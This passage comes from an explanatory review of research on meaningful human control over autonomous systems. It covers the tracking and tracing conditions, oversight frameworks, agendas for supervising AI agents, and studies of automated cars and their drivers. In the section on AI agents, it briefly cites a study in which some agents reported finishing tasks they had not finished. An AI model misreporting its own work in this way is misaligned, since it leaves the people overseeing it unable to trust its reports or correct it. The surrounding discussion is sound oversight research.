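Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer a reply that keeps tracking relevant. They say that reasons reach a system through somebody's role. The head of a research group has a reason to make time for particular students because she supervises them, so a system that tracks this reason is tracking hers. Baum and colleagues accept that the reply works only where someone has such a role. A utilitarian could still insist that roles matter only because they promote the general good, which would make her reasons agent-neutral after all. It would still be her job to act on them, and that may be enough to make her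 responsible, but then her responsibility would come from her role, and tracking would add little.

### Is the notion still too vague?

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, cites 2023 articles by Jovana Davidovic and Scott Robbins to support the point that the concept remains fairly vague and contested in law. This criticism partly applies to the Delft account too. Tracing requires someone to understand what the system can do, but this could mean knowing how it usually behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic. Kozlovski says the ambiguity is deliberate, so that people can adapt the account to different settings, and he defends the broad use of "reasons" on similar grounds. This flexibility is reasonable in a philosophical framework, but it won't help a court decide whether a particular operator knew enough.

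Kozlovski worries that reasons may not settle what to do even when a system has identified and weighed all of them. Suppose one job applicant has more experience, another has more original ideas, and neither is the better choice overall. Software that ranks one first goes beyond what the reasons support. Designers would have to decide whether the software or a person should make such choices.

### Four properties of a controllable system

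In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues tried to give designers more definite guidance. The 13 authors, including Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven, brainstormed ways to achieve tracking and tracing and grouped the results into four properties. One of their two examples is an imaginary employer that uses AI to screen job applicants. Applicants record video answers to set questions, and software scores their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice for traits such as creativity. The software was trained on interviews with current employees and their annual reviews. It lists everyone who reaches the employer's pass mark, but nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

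The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already specify an operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which automation can drive. The moral version also covers what the system ought to do. A hammer can injure someone, but that isn't an acceptable use. Likewise, software can score an applicant's face, but that doesn't mean it should. The employer may want to reduce discrimination, while applicants may want control over how they present themselves. Designers would have to investigate such reasons, state the limits explicitly and build the software to stay within them. Because people disagree about morality, the limits will remain blurred, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want humans to decide when to depart from them. Humans may also decide not to use AI for the task.

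The people and the software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. In hiring, the main difficulty is defining competence. This software was trained to detect whatever distinguished well-reviewed employees on camera, which may not be what the employer or the applicants mean by creativity or teamwork.

*Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) describes a much worse mismatch in aviation. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Faulty sensors fed wrong data to a new automatic control system that the pilots didn't understand, or even know their aircraft had.

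The third property requires people to have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The hiring manager has plenty of authority, since she sets the pass mark and makes the final decision. But she can't tell why an applicant scored badly, and if she merely signs off the list, her authority is only nominal. She needs time, training and usable information before the selection is over, not more formal power. The original tracing condition could be met by an informed person who can't change anything, and the third property rules that out.

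The remaining property links the system's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The link must run in both directions. Whoever chooses the training interviews or sets the pass mark should recognise at the time that the choice has moral consequences. If a rejected applicant later complains, the employer should be able to identify the decisions that led to the rejection, which requires good records as well as explanations of the scores. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property may be more demanding than the 2018 tracing condition.

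The screening system does badly on most of this. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a system completely lacking any of the four properties isn't under meaningful human control, but that having all four doesn't guarantee it. Each property comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context. The regulator therefore still has no threshold, though she has better questions to ask. The properties came from expert reflection, and the paper didn't test whether designers who use them build systems that people control better.

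### Control beyond the operator

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, focuses more on who can influence a system. Calvert derived nine principles from earlier work and made a general map of the people and organisations around an autonomous technology. The user, the machine and any remote supervisor are closest to the technology's behaviour. Designers, manufacturers and those who train users are further away, and governments, regulators and society are further still.

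The map shows where improvements can come from. Designers can update software and trainers can teach users, which Calvert calls distal updating. Users and machines can learn from experience, which he calls proximal updating. Unlike the earlier theory, his account also requires redundancy, such as a remote supervisor who can step in if the user fails.

Calvert's map is better than the four properties for finding a missing regulator or an untrained user, but it gives less detail about what makes a good relationship between person and machine. He admits that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because people still have to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. He is too quick to count a machine's learning as an improvement in control. As Matthias warned, learning can make a machine less predictable. It improves control only if the machine becomes more responsive to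 the right reasons and the people responsible can still understand what the machine does.

Ilse Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum had already proposed a broader framework for weapons in 2021, called Comprehensive Human Oversight. As Calvert describes it, the framework has three layers: the technology, the people who interact with it, and the institutions that govern them. It covers each layer before, during and after a weapon's deployment, so there are nine places to look for control. Verdiesen and her colleagues distinguished narrow meaningful human control, which concerns one operator and one weapon, from a broad kind, which concerns whether the system responds to ethical and societal needs.

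The framework's main advantage is that it covers what happens after an attack. Under its definition, one party is accountable to another only if the other can exercise control over it. A commander who must explain an attack to an investigator with no power to change anything would therefore not be accountable to that investigator. The framework could also help with the army whose programmers understood a weapon while its commanders took responsibility for it, because someone filling in the grid would have to say which institution passes on the programmers' knowledge before deployment. Calvert thinks later work on meaningful human control has partly addressed the shortcomings that Verdiesen and her colleagues found in the concept.

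### AI agents and their principals

Baum and colleagues apply the proximity scale to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. They imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. It has a decent reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a full diary or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of them. The agent responds well to her proximal reasons but fails her more distal commitment to supervising students.

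If she approved every message herself, she would have little need for an agent. Reviewing only the overall pattern may be too crude or too late to protect what she cares about. Baum and colleagues therefore propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when no rule applies, and when it must consult her. Afterwards she reviews what it did and revises the agenda. She might add that requests from students take priority, and that the agent must alert her if it declines several of them in a week.

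In their example, however, she hasn't written down her commitment to students, and discovers the omission only because the agent has turned them away. Baum and colleagues expect such omissions, so they make revision part of the process. But a method that relies on revision suits correspondence, where early mistakes are usually reversible, much better than it suits weapons. Inspection also requires accurate records. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which people probed working agents for failures, and some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

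Baum and colleagues also argue that the research-group leader must answer for harms that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. She owes the students an explanation and is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If her agenda was sound but the software failed to follow it, the provider must answer. The leader and the provider may both be fully answerable for the same harm. This ensures that someone owes an explanation, but not that anyone is culpable. An explanation may satisfy the students, but Sparrow wanted more than that for the soldiers bombed while trying to surrender.

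An agenda can also become a formality, with tidy documents and regular inspections that change nothing. Baum and colleagues say their requirements make this easier to spot but can't prevent it. They doubt that current agents meet those requirements, and conclude that high-risk deployments should wait until agents do.

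## Tests with automated cars, their drivers and rescue robots

Requirements for human control are useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets them. Researchers have tried to check this mostly with road vehicles, using invented cases, interviews, simulations and a controlled experiment. These methods provide different kinds of evidence, such as what follows from a simulation designer's assumptions or what a driver believes about her car.

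### Who controls a convoy?

In truck platooning, lorries drive in a close convoy, and automation makes the following lorries copy the leader's movements. In *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (2018), Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues asked who controls such a convoy. The gap between lorries may be only 0.3 seconds, so a following driver sees little except the lorry in front and can't react in time to an emergency. Drivers who have stopped paying attention may need up to 20 seconds to become fully aware of the traffic again.

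In their fictional case, the leader dislikes the signposted exit for Rotterdam's port and drives past it without telling anyone. Some of the drivers behind him notice, grab the wheel and take the exit. The others follow him and end up stranded in a provincial town. Their employer fires them because each could have turned the wheel.

Calvert and colleagues concluded that only the leader had meaningful control. The convoy responded to his intention to drive on and his plan to avoid the exit, and he understood his role. The stranded drivers' lorries did not respond to their plan to reach the port. The drivers who took the exit didn't have meaningful control either. Their lorries responded to the steering wheel, but would have carried them past the exit if they hadn't noticed it.

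This is fairer to the stranded drivers than their employer was. But the argument about the other drivers would also apply to ordinary lorry drivers, who miss the exit if they don't notice it, and nobody thinks they lack control. A better explanation would be that the convoy blocks the drivers' view and gives them little reason to keep watching.

Invented cases are useful for exposing such implications of a theory, but we can't learn from them how many real drivers would have noticed the exit. In this case, the leader's understanding of the system was assumed.

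### Which reasons should a car follow?

In the Delft dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, which Santoni de Sio helped to examine, Suryana (2026) put a more ordinary case to 18 experts on automated vehicles. An automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but it is illegal to cross the solid double yellow lines to reach it.

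Only one expert said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist, and no other expert had a background in the law on automated vehicles. Several others thought it should overtake, arguing that a car close behind can distress a cyclist and that a slow car holds up everyone else. Some experts predicted that the passenger would lose patience and take the wheel.

Experts also cited safety as a reason both for and against overtaking. One thought the car would stay back to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another wanted it to overtake because disrupted traffic is dangerous. Either choice could therefore be a response to safety, and an observer who saw only the manoeuvre couldn't tell whether it was.

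Suryana then asked the experts to rank the intentions of the cyclist, the passenger and the policymakers responsible for the road. One declined, arguing that legal and safety obligations should settle the matter rather than preferences. Of the other 17, 12 put the cyclist first and 5 put the policymakers first. Ten put the passenger last.

From the interviews, Suryana derived a principle for such cases, the kind of priority rule that the proximity scale couldn't supply. The car should protect the most vulnerable road users first and obey the law by default. It may break a traffic rule only if it can do so safely and for the public good, not just for its passenger's convenience.

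However, the ranking question made this result likely, because it described a cyclist who wanted a safe distance and a passenger who wanted to reach the office on time. The experts might have ranked the passenger's reason higher if the passenger had been on the way to hospital. The experts also came mainly from Western countries. Above all, interviews can establish which reasons experts find persuasive, but experts can be wrong about which of these are normative reasons in Veluwenkamp's sense.

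### Turning reasons into numbers

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) simulates a similar scene. A cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The policymaker cares about lane rules, the driver about time, and the cyclist about safety and comfort. The car's planning software generates several paths, and a program scores each by how well it fits these reasons.

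At every moment along a path, the program gives each reason a score between 0 and 1. It averages these scores over the whole path, and if a person has several reasons, it combines them in a weighted average. It then combines the three people's scores, S₁, S₂ and S₃:

S = B × (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1 and represent how much each person counts. B is a balancing factor that penalises unequal weights:

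B = (1 − d/s) × m

Here d is the root-mean-square difference between the chosen weights and equal weights of ⅓. The term s is the square root of the sum of the squared equal weights, and m is the smallest chosen weight divided by ⅓. B is 1 when everyone counts equally and 0 when someone doesn't count at all.

If the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, then d is 0.189, s is 0.577 and m is 0.6, so B is about 0.40. The published value is 0.487, which the formula gives if one forgets to divide by s.

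The design has a flaw that matters more than this slip. The balancing factor, B, depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number and can't change which path the program chooses. Suryana suggests that designers may sometimes need to adjust the factor to make the car favour the law, but that would work only if the factor also depended on the path. The factor also doesn't protect anyone with a tiny weight. If a weight is zero, all the paths score zero and the program has no preference. If it is 0.01, the program can almost ignore that person when it chooses a path.

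The program compared four paths: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights, the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving more weight to the cyclist favoured the large gap, and giving more to the policymaker favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which path scored highest.

The ranking also depends on how quickly each score falls. A car 1.75 metres over the centre line is in the middle of the oncoming lane, but its momentary score for lane discipline is still e^(−0.2 × 1.75), or 0.70. Once the driver has waited ten seconds longer than she is willing to, her score is e^(−0.2 × 10), or 0.14. One more second of waiting lowers her score by the same proportion as one more metre on the wrong side of the road lowers the score for lane discipline. Suryana and colleagues cite research showing that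 drivers grow impatient, but it doesn't establish that a second and a metre should count equally. The dissertation also acknowledges that a police officer might say a car either obeys the law or breaks it.

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a related simulation in which a car followed a cyclist until, after 11.5 seconds, the driver's score fell below a threshold of 0.7. This prompted the software to plan a new path, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds.

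These simulations show that software can act on stated priorities and that outsiders could inspect those priorities, but they can't show that the priorities are right. Twelve of the 17 experts put the cyclist first, yet with equal weights the car passed her with the least room. Weights based on the interviews would probably have favoured the large gap, but Suryana hasn't yet combined the two methods.

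### What Tesla drivers reported

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, analysed interviews with 103 people who had used Tesla's partial driving automation, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, on real roads. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average and covered safety, trust and everyday use. The interviewer never introduced the idea of meaningful human control, which the researchers applied afterwards. They looked for tracking in how well the car's behaviour matched drivers' expectations, and for tracing in what drivers said about responsibility and control.

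Tracking failed when the car didn't meet drivers' expectations about safety. Some failures came from the limits of the technology, and others from bad weather or poor roads. Sometimes the car performed well technically but its driver was still dissatisfied. Tracing was weaker when drivers neglected safety instructions, and varied with their confidence and which of the two systems they used.

Tesla had told FSD Beta users to keep their hands on the wheel and warned them that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", so they were in a position to understand their responsibility. But an earlier study of Tesla users by Sina Nordhoff and others had found drivers behaving like passengers and, in extreme cases, falling asleep. A sleeping driver, like the commander with the unopened manual, may be to blame but is not in control.

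Suryana and colleagues treat meaningful human control over these cars as a matter of degree. In a proposition submitted with his dissertation, Suryana states that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". Under the 2018 account, however, tracking and tracing are both strictly necessary, so a car is not under meaningful human control whenever either fails, for instance when bad weather disrupts the automation.

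In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) had already assessed tracking in 99 of the interviews. They searched the transcripts for words such as "brake" close to words such as "safe" or "trust", then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. The car had failed to do so in all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe and in 13 of the 54 where they felt safe.

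The first result is almost true by definition, since a driver whose car frightens her will rarely say it did what she wanted. The 13 exceptions are more informative. In one, the driver felt safe because he kept his foot near the accelerator and could override sudden braking. He and the car together tracked his reasons, although the car alone did not.

The coding of other exceptions looks doubtful. One driver praised his car for leaving the indicator on throughout a lane change, but the researchers counted this as a failure to track because human drivers often turn it off sooner. Another car moved into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be. They counted this as a failure too, although the move served the driver's more distal reason of arriving sooner.

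The interviewees came largely from Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had selected the FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, so they were probably more enthusiastic and more careful than most drivers. Pedestrians and cyclists who met these cars might have judged the cars differently. The 2025 analysis also treats reasons as expectations, but a driver can expect things she has no good reason to want.

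### Sharing the wheel or taking turns

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested 24 drivers in a simulator, which let the researchers make the automation fail on purpose. Each driver wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept to 50 km/h, and the driver had to overtake nine slower vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. Each driver completed one manual drive and then eight automated ones. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit him if the driver hadn't intervened.

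In four of the automated drives, the driver and the automation shared the steering, both applying force to the wheel at the same time. In the other four they traded it, so the automation gave up the steering when the driver pushed hard enough and began to take it back about a second after she relaxed.

Drivers reacted faster with shared steering than with traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations. Shared steering also required less peak force and left more time before a possible collision with the motorcyclist. Part of the difference in reaction times may come from the measurement, because George and colleagues detected the driver's first response differently in each mode. Both modes were deliberately simple, and the traded mode lacked the audible warnings that a better system might provide.

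After each automated drive, the drivers rated statements such as "I felt responsible for the driving task" from 1 to 10. Most of the statements came from the four properties of a controllable system. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between the drivers' behaviour and their ratings, but the data supported only one. The more the drivers and the automation pushed against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001).

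Drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This finding could easily be chance, because a cautious correction for 15 tests would require a p-value below about 0.003. The link between conflict and feeling misunderstood is more secure.

If drivers who feel more in control do react later, it is hard to explain why. They may become complacent, but that doesn't fit the finding that shared steering produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control. George and colleagues also suggest that late reactions require bigger corrections, which make people notice their own influence more. Under either explanation, feeling in control is poor evidence of being able to avoid a motorcyclist.

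A driver's feeling of being understood by the automation is also poor evidence of tracking. The automation followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, and no information about the driver could change it. The vehicle responded to the driver's hands, but the automation did not track anyone's intentions. Some drivers still felt that it understood them, presumably because the path happened to suit them.

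George and colleagues infer that careful tuning may be enough to make drivers feel understood. They also propose that manufacturers could submit such experiments as evidence when seeking approval for a car. The first idea weakens the second, because a manufacturer could improve its ratings by making the steering wheel gentler without making the car respond to any more human reasons. A regulator should therefore not accept the ratings on their own.

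Drivers rated their responsibility highly in both modes, probably in part because the instructions told them that the automation might fail and that they had to intervene. Making people feel responsible for a system built to fail seems much easier than making sure they can do what that responsibility requires.

The drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and came from Delft's student and research community, so the results may not hold for other people. The group was also small, so some of the 14 links the study did not confirm may be real.

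The written comments also need caution. Two researchers coded them for factors that affected the drivers' experience, and at first agreed on only 38 of 57. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was −0.20, which is worse than chance. Kappa can be misleading when coders almost never agree that something is absent, and an alternative measure gave a moderate 0.54. The coders later settled their differences by discussion, but their list of factors is better treated as a source of ideas for further experiments than as a set of findings.

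### Rescue robots and the problem of tracing

The simulator study drew on 2024 work by Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman about people and robots fighting fires together in a computer game. George and colleagues say this approach also combines people's own reports with measurements of how they interact with the machine. It addresses tracing but not tracking. The game is less realistic than the driving simulator because players choose between separate actions rather than steering continuously.

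Unlike the driving study, the firefighting approach assesses situation awareness, meaning how well a person understands what is going on around her. George and colleagues omitted this to keep their questionnaire short. The omission matters for tracing, because a driver can rate her responsibility ten out of ten without knowing what her car is about to do. Verhagen and colleagues also insisted on objective measurements, because people's impressions can't confirm that they have control.

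Suryana concluded that simulator data can capture some aspects of tracking, at least in particular events such as a struggle over the wheel, but that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. In the experiment, neither the number of times drivers took over nor how far they departed from the planned path predicted how responsible they felt. With only 24 drivers, this is weak support for such a general conclusion. A better argument is that two drivers could make the same swerve, one because she knew the system's weaknesses and her own duty, and the other by reflex. To tell them apart, researchers have to question the drivers and test what they know.

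In both the Tesla interviews and the experiment, people tolerated a car's mistakes more easily when they could override it without effort. The results also suggest a conflict between the tracking and tracing conditions. Another of Suryana's propositions is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Some drivers in the simulator made comments that fit this, saying that distrust and dangerous moments made them feel more responsible and monotonous stretches less so. If the proposition is true, a car that tracks its driver's reasons well will gradually weaken her sense that she must answer for it. Someone else, most plausibly a person who designs or sells the car, would then have to meet the tracing condition, but these studies tested it only among drivers.
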